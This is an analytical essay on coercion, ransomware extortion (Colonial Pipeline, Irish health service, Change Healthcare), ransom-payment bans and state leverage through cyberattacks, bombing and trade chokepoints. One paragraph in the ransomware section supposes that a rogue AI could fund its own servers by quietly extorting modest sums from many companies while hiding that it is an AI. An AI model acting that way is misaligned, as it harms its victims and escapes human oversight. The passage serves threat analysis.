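Ireland could not easily repeat its experience of 1970, because few people now carry a chequebook and cashiers in large supermarkets are unlikely to know their customers' finances. Cash is still the simplest replacement for card payments, and many Spanish and Portuguese shops took nothing else during the 2025 blackout. But surveys by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, found that the share of people who had used cash for their latest purchase fell from about 40% in 2010 to around 10% in the early 2020s. When few customers pay in cash, shops keep less change and banks close cash machines, so people can't quickly return to cash.

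Traditional British landlines draw power from the telephone exchange, so a simple corded phone works when the house has no electricity. Phone companies plan to switch that network off by the end of January 2027. The replacement runs over broadband and stops working in a power cut unless the home has a battery. The regulator, Ofcom, requires companies to offer customers who depend on a landline a way to call the emergency services for at least one hour during a power cut. That minimum is much shorter than the Iberian blackout, which lasted most of a day for some homes.

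Manual skills are harder to count. They can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up, as experienced workers retire and new ones learn only the automated process. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. A short course is enough to maintain that skill, but running an old production line by hand may take years of experience.

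New technology has also added fallbacks. Iranians with satellite equipment could get online without the country's networks, and a charged phone can serve as a torch, a map and a store of documents. Cash and analogue phones are clearly in decline, but these newer fallbacks make it uncertain how well a society would cope overall. Many of them need electricity, however, and a shop with three payment apps can't use any of them if they all need the same internet connection and it fails.

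Some governments are trying to restore their countries' lost ability to cope when systems fail. In 2024 Sweden sent every household a new edition of its brochure *In Case of Crisis or War*, which advises people to be able to manage for a week and to keep some cash at home. That same year, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash. A report that Zwaan co-wrote recommends that Dutch households store enough food for eight days, rather than the three days their government advises.

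The Riksbank also set July 1, 2026 as its target date for letting people buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card when the shop can't reach the bank. The terminal stores the payment and sends it later, so someone bears the loss if the customer doesn't have the money. Irish publicans took the same risk in 1970, but they knew their customers. Offline card systems can limit the risk by capping how much each customer may spend, though a lower cap also means people run out of ways to pay sooner.

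## When attackers demand a ransom, who pays and what does it buy?

Many ransomware victims pay even though they could improvise without the affected systems. Gangs have made thousands of demands, which makes ransomware the best-documented kind of digital coercion. Nearly all the demands are for money, so these cases mainly show how people respond when conceding means giving up little.

### Colonial Pipeline

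Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's office systems. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked those systems and copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data.

Colonial, not DarkSide, shut down the pipeline. Joseph Blount (2021), Colonial's chief executive at the time, testified in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security* that a control-room supervisor ordered the shutdown in case the malware spread to the computers that run the pipeline. Staff started at 5:55 and had closed all 5,500 miles by 6:10. A month later, investigators still had no evidence that the attackers had reached those computers.

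Blount decided to negotiate that same evening, and on Saturday the company paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. He did not yet know how much of the network the attack had affected, according to the hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022). The company took days to find out that its backups were good. Colonial's emergency plan did not cover ransoms.

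Fortune (2021) reported that DarkSide sent a decryption tool, but it was so slow that Colonial kept restoring systems from its own backups. Mandiant, the security firm that ran the recovery, later told Congress that the tool had worked but the backups were quicker, according to SC Media. Blount said the company had made some use of the keys, which were "not perfect".

Within hours of the shutdown, staff were running some local lines by hand. The main restart began on the evening of Wednesday, May 12, about five and a half days after the shutdown, and the Department of Energy says the whole system was running again the next day. The office systems took much longer, and Colonial was only just bringing back seven finance systems in the week of the June hearing.

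In June, the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid. That was 85% of the coins, but bitcoin's price had fallen, so they were worth only $2.3 million, about half the ransom's value when Colonial paid it.

### How much of the harm did the attackers cause?

Colonial lost its office systems, some confidential data and the ransom to the attack. The company stopped the fuel itself as a precaution, which may well have been sensible. Filling stations ran out largely because drivers rushed to buy fuel.

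By the fifth day, more than 1,000 stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel, mainly because of panic buying, according to analysts quoted by the Associated Press in Fortune (2021). The number peaked at over 16,000 of the country's roughly 150,000 stations, and Hart Energy reported shortages even in places the pipeline does not serve. The fuel-data company OPIS calculated that fuel volumes rose by 8.5% in a week.

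An expert quoted by Inverse thought normal fuel stocks could cover a closure of less than seven days if nobody panicked. If so, the stocks could have outlasted this outage, and drivers might have noticed very little if they had stayed calm. But local stocks vary, so some places would probably have run short anyway.

The Colonial shutdown had only a small effect on fuel prices. The University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) describes a study by Tsvetanov and Slaria, who compared daily prices in different cities to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the economic recovery, which was already raising prices. They found that the shutdown added an average of four cents a gallon in the affected areas, and hardly anything until the pipeline was about to reopen. Wholesale prices also rose less than in 2016, when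 a leak closed Colonial's petrol line for six days, according to Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* (2021). It attributes the smaller rise partly to a worldwide glut of fuel.

Federal and state governments also quickly relaxed rules on transporting and selling fuel. The White House (2021) listed measures that let fuel-truck drivers work longer hours in 18 states and Washington, D.C., and let some areas sell fuel that did not meet the usual air-quality rules. North Carolina and Georgia allowed heavier trucks. Refiners later got permission to send fuel up the coast on ships that could not normally carry it. Nobody seems to have measured how much each step helped.

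Better planning might have shortened the closure. The pipeline safety regulator alleged that Colonial's failure to prepare for a manual restart had contributed to the closure's national impact, and proposed a penalty of $986,400 (Luczak, in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*).

DarkSide therefore benefited from a cautious supervisor, a weak plan for manual operation and many worried drivers, none of which an attacker can rely on. The queues for fuel don't explain the payment, because Colonial paid on the second day, before most stations ran dry. Blount said his main worry on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

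### Was it worth paying?

Colonial's choice fits the decision rule from the first section, that conceding is cheaper when (p − q) × H > C. Suppose, using an invented but modest figure, that each day without the pipeline cost the company and the public 10 cents for each of the 100 million gallons it usually carried per day. That is $10 million a day, or $50 million for a five-day closure.

The ransom was $4.4 million, so paying made sense if it reduced the chance of that loss by at least 4.4 / 50, or about nine percentage points. Blount could easily have believed that paying would do this on the first evening, when the state of the backups was still unknown.

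With hindsight, the payment bought very little. Restoring from backups was faster than using the key, so the closure would probably have lasted about as long without the payment, which means that p and q were nearly equal. Blount had in effect bought insurance against bad backups and didn't need it. Paying a ransom and then restoring from backups is fairly common. In 2020, a fifth of the clients of the law firm BakerHostetler who restored their systems from backups also paid a ransom, SC Media reported.

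Whether paying made financial sense depended heavily on the size of the demand. On these figures, if DarkSide had demanded $60 million, refusing would have cost less than paying, even if the key were certain to work at once.

### Ireland, Costa Rica and Change Healthcare

| Victim | Ransom | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million | Paid the next day | A slow key; fuel flowing again after five and a half days |
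| Ireland's health service, 2021 | About $20 million demanded | Refused | A free key after six days; about four months to restore nearly everything |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million, later $20 million, according to the gang | Refused | Stolen files published; tax and customs systems down for about two months |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $22 million | Paid | A second demand for the same data; months of recovery |

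A week after the Colonial attack, a gang called Conti locked much of the Irish health service's network. The service switched off all its systems to contain the damage, and the government said it would not pay. Six days later Conti handed over a decryption key for free, though it kept threatening to publish patients' records. Its reasons are unclear, but it may have wanted to avoid the police attention that comes with disrupting a country's hospitals.

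The Irish case comes close to showing what a ransom would have bought, because the health service got the decryption key without paying. The accounting firm PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, concluded that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key and that some data would have been lost, since not everything had an offline backup. Even with the key, staff needed until September to decrypt all the servers and restore nearly all the applications. They had to unlock, clean and check each system before hospitals could rely on it, and paying would not have removed that work.

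Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022 and then other public bodies. The government refused to pay. Customs staff went back to paper, which delayed trade, and many teachers were paid late. Rodrigo Chaves took office as president in May and declared a national emergency. Conti urged Costa Ricans to protest in the streets until the government paid, and said it meant to overthrow the government. There was no uprising, and Chaves didn't pay either.

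This refusal is weak evidence of how other ransom demands would turn out. Conti was about to shut down, and its declared support for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine had made victims afraid that paying it would break sanctions. Analysts at the security firm AdvIntel thought that Conti mainly wanted publicity and that its real ransom demand was far lower than the public figures. A more determined attacker might have put more pressure on the country. Refusing also did not protect Costa Rica from other attackers, as a different group's ransomware disrupted its public health system at the end of May.

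Change Healthcare processes insurance claims for a large share of American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. When ransomware hit the company in February 2024, many of them could not get paid, and its parent company, UnitedHealth, lent them billions of dollars to replace the missing cash. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that he had decided to pay the ransom to protect patients' data.

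But BlackCat, the gang whose software was used in the attack, apparently kept the whole $22 million and disappeared. Like many gangs, it hired out its software to partners, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. The affiliate behind this attack complained that it had received nothing and said it still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, threatened to publish the files unless UnitedHealth paid again. The breach affected about 190 million people.

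### How many victims pay?

Colonial and Change Healthcare are famous partly because they paid. Most victims now seem to refuse, though estimates of how many vary widely. The table compares figures from two companies. Those from Coveware, a negotiation firm, come from its archive and from Paganini (2025), *Ransomware payments hit record low*. Those from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

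| Year | Share of Coveware's clients who paid | Chainalysis' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37% (last quarter) | 78.9% |
| 2023 | Not shown | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 28% (early in the year) | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 23% (third quarter) | 28.8% |

In the second quarter of 2026, the share of clients that paid a ransom fell to another record low, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). When attackers stole data without locking anything, 15% of clients paid, down from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 (TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*).

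The two series move in the same direction but have little else in common. In 2022, the payment rate in one was about twice the rate in the other. Coveware counts only victims who hired it. Including firms that restore their systems without calling a negotiator would lower its rate, while including those that pay quietly would raise it. Three-quarters of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved organisations with between 11 and 10,000 employees, so its figures provide little evidence about governments. Coveware also belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and benefits if customers think paying is a bad idea.

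A change in the mix of attacks could also lower the share of victims who pay. Victims are less likely to pay to keep stolen data private than to recover encrypted files, so if more gangs steal data without encrypting it, the overall rate will fall even if victims of encryption are just as willing to pay.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is the latest in a seven-year series covering organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, this time in 17 countries. The series' 2025 edition found that about half of the organisations whose data had been encrypted had paid. But surveys depend on what people are willing to admit, and Sophos sells security products. Paying has probably become less common, but any single figure for the share of victims who pay is less certain.

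Gangs have collected almost as much money from fewer payments. According to Computing, they claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. If the Chainalysis rate is a share of those claims, the number of payments fell by about a third (1.5 × 28.8 / 63.8 ≈ 0.68). The median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000, which offset most of that drop. Coveware's clients pay more, with a median of $150,000 and an average of $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. A few very large payments to keep stolen data private, some by law firms, raised the average.

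### Keys are more reliable than silence

The chance of still suffering the harm after paying, q in the decision rule, depends on what the victim is buying. A victim who buys a decryption key can test it. In 2021, BakerHostetler said that 98% of its clients who paid had received a working decryption tool, SC Media reported.

Promises to delete stolen files are less reliable. For years, advisers told victims that the gang LockBit had a financial reason to keep such promises. When police seized its systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. Coveware now argues that the advice looked sound only because nobody had checked it for so long.

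In a similar case in June 2026, somebody reportedly paid a group called Icarus to delete records belonging to customers of the software company Klue, but a second group had kept the customers' names and samples of the data, and could still extort them. The low payment rate for stolen data suggests victims have realized that paying may not end the extortion.

### Why encryption works as coercion

In *The Political Economy of Ransomware* (2021), political scientist Jenny Jun uses game theory to explain why encryption is a better way of taking hostages than a siege or a bombing campaign.

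Hackers who threaten a future attack may not be believed unless they give details, but those details can let the target close the security hole. Ransomware gangs avoid this problem by attacking first and negotiating afterwards, when the locked files prove that they can do what they say.

Attackers also spend almost nothing to keep up the pressure, because encrypted files stay encrypted without further effort. The victim therefore gains little by waiting unless it can restore the data itself. By contrast, an army besieging a city has to feed its soldiers, so the people inside can hope that it will give up and go home.

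The harm from ransomware is also reversible, which Schelling thought a coercer needs. A city has less to gain from surrendering as bombing destroys more of it, but a decryption key could in principle restore all the encrypted data at once. The exception is an attack like NotPetya, for which no working key exists.

Victims also need assurance that the gang will do what it promises. Jun notes that gangs often unlock a few files for free to prove that the key works. They could also automate the exchange of payment for the key, or show the victim how they got in so that it can stop them from returning.

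Jun's argument persuasively explains why victims pay, but it makes encryption look more powerful than it often is. Victims with good backups can undo the harm themselves, as Colonial did. Even a real decryption key may not restore everything at once. The Irish health service had one and still took four months to recover.

A gang's reputation is also a weaker guarantee than it looks. A gang that wants to collect future ransoms has a reason to keep its word, but only while that future business is worth more than what it could gain by cheating. BlackCat, which the FBI had disrupted a few months earlier, apparently valued $22 million more than its reputation. A gang may therefore be harder to trust when the ransom is very large than when it is small.

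### Would it work for political demands?

Jun expects states to try encrypting other countries' systems for political ends. She argues that this probably could not force a country to surrender but might persuade an American ally to stop enforcing sanctions. She compares it to Iran's seizure of a South Korean tanker in January 2021. Iran wanted $7 billion that South Korean banks had frozen and, by her account, got $1 billion released in exchange for the crew. She sees no fundamental reason why a state could not do the same with an encrypted factory or pipeline.

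This is plausible for small demands, but larger political demands lack several of the advantages that make ransomware work. DarkSide needed the consent of one chief executive, who could pay within a day and keep it quiet. A government usually needs the agreement of ministers, legislators or courts to change a major policy, and has to defend the change in public. Ransoms are also easier to negotiate because a gang can accept half the money, while a demand such as a resignation is harder to divide.

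Political demands create a second assurance problem, this one for the attacker, because a government can break its promise once it has its data back. An attacker could withhold some of the data until the government complied, but the government would then have less reason to agree. Bitcoin payments are harder to take back, though part of a ransom paid to DarkSide was recovered.

The sums suggest that ransomware gangs have limited leverage. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, estimates that ransomware causes $50 to $75 billion in damage a year and earns the gangs around $1 billion. In *We Know You Can Pay a Million*, she compares this to wrecking a car to steal a pair of sunglasses. Both figures are rough, but the gangs clearly do far more damage than they can turn into concessions.

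A rogue AI that wanted money could still do well by copying these attackers. It could demand modest sums from many companies without revealing that it was an AI, and spend the proceeds on servers. Even on a large scale, this extortion would take far less leverage than making a whole society obey, because each victim would only have to pay what it could afford.

### Should governments ban ransom payments?

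Shortland points out in The International Risk Podcast's *Inside the Ransomware Economy* that paying may limit the damage to one victim while keeping ransomware profitable. In the decision rule, the victim's C is the ransom and perhaps some embarrassment, but society's C also includes the attacks that the ransom will fund. A ban on payment makes the victim take those attacks into account. It can also help the victim in the negotiation, because attackers have no reason to threaten people they know cannot pay.

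The main objection to a ban on ransom payments is that some victims have no good alternative. Blount did not know on the first evening whether Colonial's backups worked. If they had failed, a ban could have kept the pipeline closed for longer. In hospitals, patients could die, and TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* cites the death of a patient after the attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Negotiators it quotes warn that some gangs would respond with more aggressive threats, and that a ban would not deter attackers who want disruption instead of money.

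The British government plans to forbid ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The Home Office consulted on a targeted ban in January 2025, and 72% of respondents supported one, according to Quinn, in *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts*. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) confirmed the plans on December 3, 2026. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

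The UK government has dropped a more ambitious proposal to make victims not covered by its planned ban on ransom payments tell officials before paying, so that it could block payments that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but will have to disclose a payment only after making it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

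For security reasons, the government also does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators that the ban covers. Criminals can recognise a hospital or a school, but they may not know whether a private company is allowed to pay, and a ban can't deter an attacker who doesn't know it applies. Martin adds that many gangs attack any organisation they can get into, with little regard for who it is. They might not learn about the ban until the negotiation, when the systems are already locked.

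Gangs also have to believe that the government will enforce the ban. If a hospital had no usable backups and patients were at risk, ministers would be under great pressure to let it pay, and every other gang would learn from that single exception that hospitals can still pay.

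## Have states won concessions by cyberattack or by cutting off essentials?

Governments have rarely won concessions by attacking a rival's computers. They usually want the rival to change its policies, whereas ransomware gangs want money, which a company can hand over in a day. Governments have done better by cutting off something the rival could not easily replace, such as access to international banking or supplies of a metal.

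### Why cyberattacks make poor threats

Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, applied the theory of coercion to cyber operations (hacking by or for a government). In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (2023), Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Poznansky note that victims struggle to tell who attacked them, that attackers can't announce an attack without risking their access, and that most attacks do little harm and are reversible.

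A cyberattack conveys a demand poorly when the victim does not know who launched it. Suppose a government's tax system fails while it is in separate disputes with two neighbours. It cannot give way until it knows which neighbour is responsible and what that neighbour wants. The attacker could identify itself and state its demand, but it would then lose the deniability that made hacking attractive.

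An attacker that reveals a cyber weapon can lose more than its access to one system. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, Miguel Alberto Gomez gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet's discovery would also have alerted Iran to the spies who had helped deliver it.

The effects of a cyberattack are also hard to predict. Malware may fail when it is used, or spread to bystanders as NotPetya did. It may also damage something the target's leaders don't much care about. An attack on banks, for example, puts little pressure on a government whose main worry is what its citizens read online.

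Johansmeyer (2026) argues in *Small and Unthreatening* that even NotPetya's financial damage was much more limited and reversible than people had feared. Johansmeyer sees this as a reason for armed forces to hack more, as a less destructive alternative to bombing. But threatening less destruction also puts less pressure on the victim, especially if the victim can repair the damage without the attacker's help.

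A coercer would also have difficulty assuring its target that giving in would end the threat. States constantly spy on each other's networks, using much the same tools they would use to damage them. A government that gave in would probably keep finding the coercer's software on its computers, and it could not tell whether this was ordinary spying or preparation for the next demand. In the decision rule from the first section, q would therefore stay high whatever the attacker promised.

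Choosing to hack rather than use force can also suggest weak resolve. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that leaders often turn to hacking to avoid the sacrifices that force requires. A target that guesses this may expect the attacker to give up before the dispute demands such sacrifices.

### How often has it worked?

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built a dataset of publicly known cyber operations between rival states, excluding ordinary crime. Each entry is a whole operation, which may include thousands of separate intrusions. Coders record more than 20 features of each operation, such as the target, the severity and whether the target made a concession.

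The dataset has grown over time. The figures from the researchers' 2018 book, *Cyber Strategy*, come from a review of it by Newsome (2018). Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, used a longer period, and Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes version 2.0 of the dataset.

| Edition | Period | Operations | Followed by a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
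| 2018 book | 2000 to 2014 | 192 | 5.7% (about 11) |
| Valeriano and Jensen | 2000 to 2016 | 272 | 4% (11) |
| Version 2.0 | 2000 to 2020 | 433 | 2.8% (about 12) |

The dataset more than doubled, but the number of concessions barely changed, which suggests that almost none of the added operations produced a concession.

Newsome objects that these percentages are misleading because most of the attackers were not seeking concessions. Spies, for instance, want to go unnoticed. The criticism is fair, since 61% of the operations in version 2.0 were espionage and 28% were simple disruptions, while only 10.7%, or about 46, aimed to damage or destroy something. Excluding espionage would raise the success rate to about 7%, and crediting every concession to the 46 destructive operations would raise it to about 26%.

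Even the lower of these figures may be too high. In all 11 successes that Valeriano and Jensen counted, the attacker also used other means such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. Most involved long American campaigns against foreign spying, usually by China or Russia. The United States responded to Chinese hacking with covert retaliation, for example, but also negotiated a 2015 agreement to limit commercial hacking, so nobody can say how much the retaliation contributed.

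Threats that never became public are missing from the data, including any that worked without an attack. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that economic coercion often succeeds when sanctions are only threatened. But private threats that failed are missing too, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the recorded one.

The data also contain no very severe attacks. The coders rate each operation from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, and none of the 433 scored above six. The low success rate is therefore good evidence about the attacks states have carried out, but weak evidence about an attack that would cut off a country's electricity for weeks.

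War does not seem to make ordinary cyberattacks more persuasive. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) compared the timing of cyberattacks and of fighting in Ukraine and Syria, and found that the attacks had no visible effect on how either side fought.

### Sony and Albania

People who think cyber coercion can work often cite North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. Hackers damaged the company's network, leaked confidential emails and demanded that Sony withdraw the film. In December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. The large American chains dropped the film, and Sony cancelled its Christmas Day release. After President Obama criticised the decision, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

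In *On Cyber Coercion*, Sharp (2017) considers the attack on Sony a success for North Korea. Sharp argues that cyberattacks coerce by harming the other side and by dividing or discrediting its leaders, until resisting is more painful than giving in. The attack cost Sony $80 million, a top executive stepped down, and fewer people saw the film than otherwise would have. North Korea faced only largely symbolic American sanctions in response.

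The dataset lists the same attack as a failure, because Sony changed its behaviour but the outcome was not the one North Korea wanted. Newsome disagrees, because the distributors and then Sony gave way. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. North Korea did not stop people from seeing the film, but it made a large company change its plans and lost very little by doing so. Another studio also dropped a thriller set in North Korea, so the attack may have worked better as deterrence than as compellence.

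The cinemas, however, were responding to a threat of physical violence. The hack may have made that threat more believable, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the threat itself. Sony also gave up only one cinema release, a much smaller concession than a change in a country's foreign policy.

Sharp accepts that a film studio is easier to coerce than a state, and thinks the method suits strong states dealing with weaker opponents. In 2022 Iran attacked a weaker opponent, Albania, which had fewer than three million people and had sheltered the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. That July, hackers disrupted the Albanian government's online services, only months after it had moved most of its paperwork to the internet.

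Albania did not expel the group. On September 7, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. According to the Modern War Institute article, Albania also considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. Albania still did not concede after another attack disrupted its border-control system a few days later.

The MEK had postponed a summit that it planned to hold in Albania that July, citing terrorist threats. In June 2023, Albanian police raided its camp, saying the group had broken an agreement to stay out of politics. Iran would have welcomed both events, but there is no public evidence that the cyberattacks caused either.

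Sony could present its retreat as a matter of public safety, and it had cinema chains to blame. If Albania had expelled the exiles straight after an attack, it would obviously have been surrendering. The Elcano Royal Institute paper draws on Schelling's point that giving in to a compellent threat is conspicuous, so it can invite further demands from the coercer and anyone else watching. Albania also had powerful allies, and American investigators helped it respond to the attack.

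### Bombing civilians

Cyberattacks may coerce poorly simply because they don't hurt enough. If so, far more violent methods should work better.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing civilians rarely makes a government concede. When bombing does work, it usually works by convincing the enemy's leaders that they can't achieve their military aims, which Pape calls denial. People who have lost their homes or electricity are often too busy coping to turn on their government, and many blame the attacker. Pape argues that even Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because its leaders no longer expected to defeat an invasion. Schelling had put much more weight on the fear of further atomic bombs, and historians still disagree about which reason mattered more.

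Serbia in 1999 is a possible exception. NATO bombed the country for 78 days and cut off much of its electricity before its president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Stephen Hosmer argued in *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001) that Milošević gave in largely because he expected heavier bombing of Serbia's infrastructure if he refused. But Russia had also stopped supporting his position by then, and the terms allowed him to stay in office.

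Russia's strikes on Ukraine are a harder test. In October 2022, Russia began firing large numbers of missiles and drones at Ukraine's power system. By the Ukrainian government's count, the attacks knocked out more than nine gigawatts of generating capacity in the spring of 2024 alone, about half of the previous winter's peak consumption. In January 2026, strikes left thousands of apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating during severe cold.

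By then Ukraine had still not accepted Russia's main demands, which included giving up territory and limiting the size of its army. People lived with scheduled power cuts and relied on generators and imported electricity while crews repaired what they could. In December 2022, after two months of strikes, about 85% of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that their country should not give up any territory. By the end of 2024, that figure had fallen to about half. Years of casualties and Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023 contributed to the decline, and the blackouts may have as well.

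The decision rule helps explain why such enormous harm did not make Ukraine concede. Conceding would have put millions of people under Russian rule and left the rest of the country less able to resist the next attack, so C was very high. Russia had also broken its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, so Ukrainians had little reason to expect that conceding would end the harm.

The strikes did lead to one small bargain. In March 2025, under American pressure, Russia and Ukraine agreed to pause attacks on each other's energy facilities for 30 days, though each soon accused the other of breaking the deal. Neither side had to give up territory, and Ukraine could offer in return to pause its own strikes on Russian oil refineries.

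The missile campaign did far more damage than the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, and Ukraine still did not surrender. But Ukrainians believed that they were fighting for their survival, and other countries sent them money, equipment and electricity. A society that had less to lose by conceding, or nobody to help it, might give in sooner.

### Nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of the power to hurt, but researchers disagree about whether they help states compel others. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined a large set of threats between states since 1918. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those from other states.

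According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), their explanation is that such threats lack credibility. A state that used nuclear weapons to seize a province or change a neighbour's policy would suffer huge political, economic and social damage, even if the neighbour could not retaliate. Its leaders might also be unwilling to kill so many people. The threatened harm is vast, but p, the chance that the coercer will carry out the threat, is close to zero.

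Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion after studying 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. States with the larger arsenal achieved their aims 54% of the time, and those with the smaller one 15%. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal also found that nuclear states tend to do better in crises against non-nuclear opponents.

The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at explicit demands, while Kroenig looked at which side won a crisis, which may have depended on deterrence as well as compellence. A nuclear state might also get many small concessions without making a threat, and threaten openly only when it wants something the other side is determined to keep. Its explicit threats would then often fail even if its weapons were useful. The cyber data have the same problem because they leave out private threats.

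*Out of the Loop Again* also finds that automating the use of nuclear weapons could make threats more useful for coercion, presumably because no leader could then decide against carrying them out. The paper stresses that this is not a reason for states to build such a system.

### Control over what others need

Governments have had more success using peaceful trade and finance as leverage. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and deny its opponents access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

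SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. In March 2012, under European sanctions and heavy American pressure, it disconnected dozens of Iranian banks. Along with restrictions on oil sales, this made it much harder for Iran to earn and move foreign currency. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015, and most of the banks rejoined SWIFT in early 2016.

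Lonergan and Poznansky report that many experts think the wish for sanctions relief helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but stress that the pressure took years and the cooperation of many countries. The sanctions that the United States restored after leaving the nuclear agreement in 2018 did little to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. By then Iran had learned that complying might not keep sanctions away, so a new promise of relief was less persuasive.

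The United States coerced the Chinese telecoms company ZTE much faster. In April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, so it stopped its main operations within a month. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept monitors chosen by the American government. The ban ended in July.

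China used a similar method against the United States in 2025. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. On April 4, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell sharply, and by early June several carmakers had halted some production. That summer China agreed to approve exports faster, and the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling China chip-design software and ethane.

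In October, China announced much wider controls, some of which covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff, which set off the cryptocurrency crash. Three weeks later, both governments backed down. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States dropped the threatened tariff, cut another tariff from 20% to 10%, and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

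China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans, so this was a bargain between two governments that could hurt each other. But the United States eased restrictions it had described as matters of national security, and no known cyberattack has achieved that. China kept the licensing system from April, so it could slow exports again whenever it chose.

### Why the size of the demand matters

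Russia's gas exports to Europe are a useful test because Russia used them to back two very different demands. In the spring of 2022, it told European buyers to pay through a Russian bank that would convert their euros into roubles. Poland, Bulgaria and Finland refused and lost their supply, but many large buyers, including the main importers in Germany and Italy, found a way to comply. They still paid the same amount in euros, so complying did them little harm beyond some embarrassment.

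By September 2022, Russia had stopped most of its pipeline deliveries and was blaming European sanctions, but the European Union kept the sanctions in place. Its members bought gas elsewhere, filled their storage and used less, at enormous expense, and a mild winter helped them. Russia could do much more harm by then than in the spring, but it was also demanding a much larger concession.

The table compares some of these cases.

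| Case | Did the target know who was responsible? | Could the coercer prolong and reverse the harm? | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, 2022 | It named Iran after about eight weeks | Hardly; Albania could restore its own systems | Stop sheltering an opposition group | Refused |
| Ukraine's grid, from 2022 | Yes | It could prolong the harm but not undo it | Territory and limits on the army | Refused as of January 2026 |
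| Russian gas, spring 2022 | Yes | Yes | Use a Russian bank | Many buyers complied |
| Russian gas, from autumn 2022 | Yes | Partly | Lift sanctions | Refused |
| Iranian banks, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Limit the nuclear programme | Agreement after three years |
| ZTE, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Pay a fine and accept monitors | Accepted within two months |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Ease tariffs and export controls | Partly granted |

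China could make a credible threat without revealing a secret capability, because everyone knew where the metals came from. It could keep refusing licences at modest cost, and an official could restart exports with a signature. Hackers who wipe a ministry's computers have none of these advantages. They may be able to claim the attack and prove their role, but the ministry will start its own repairs immediately.

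In these successful cases, the target could also meet the demands and survive. ZTE stayed in business, and Iran kept a smaller nuclear programme. It is harder to find a government that gave up territory or its hold on power because its supplies were cut off.

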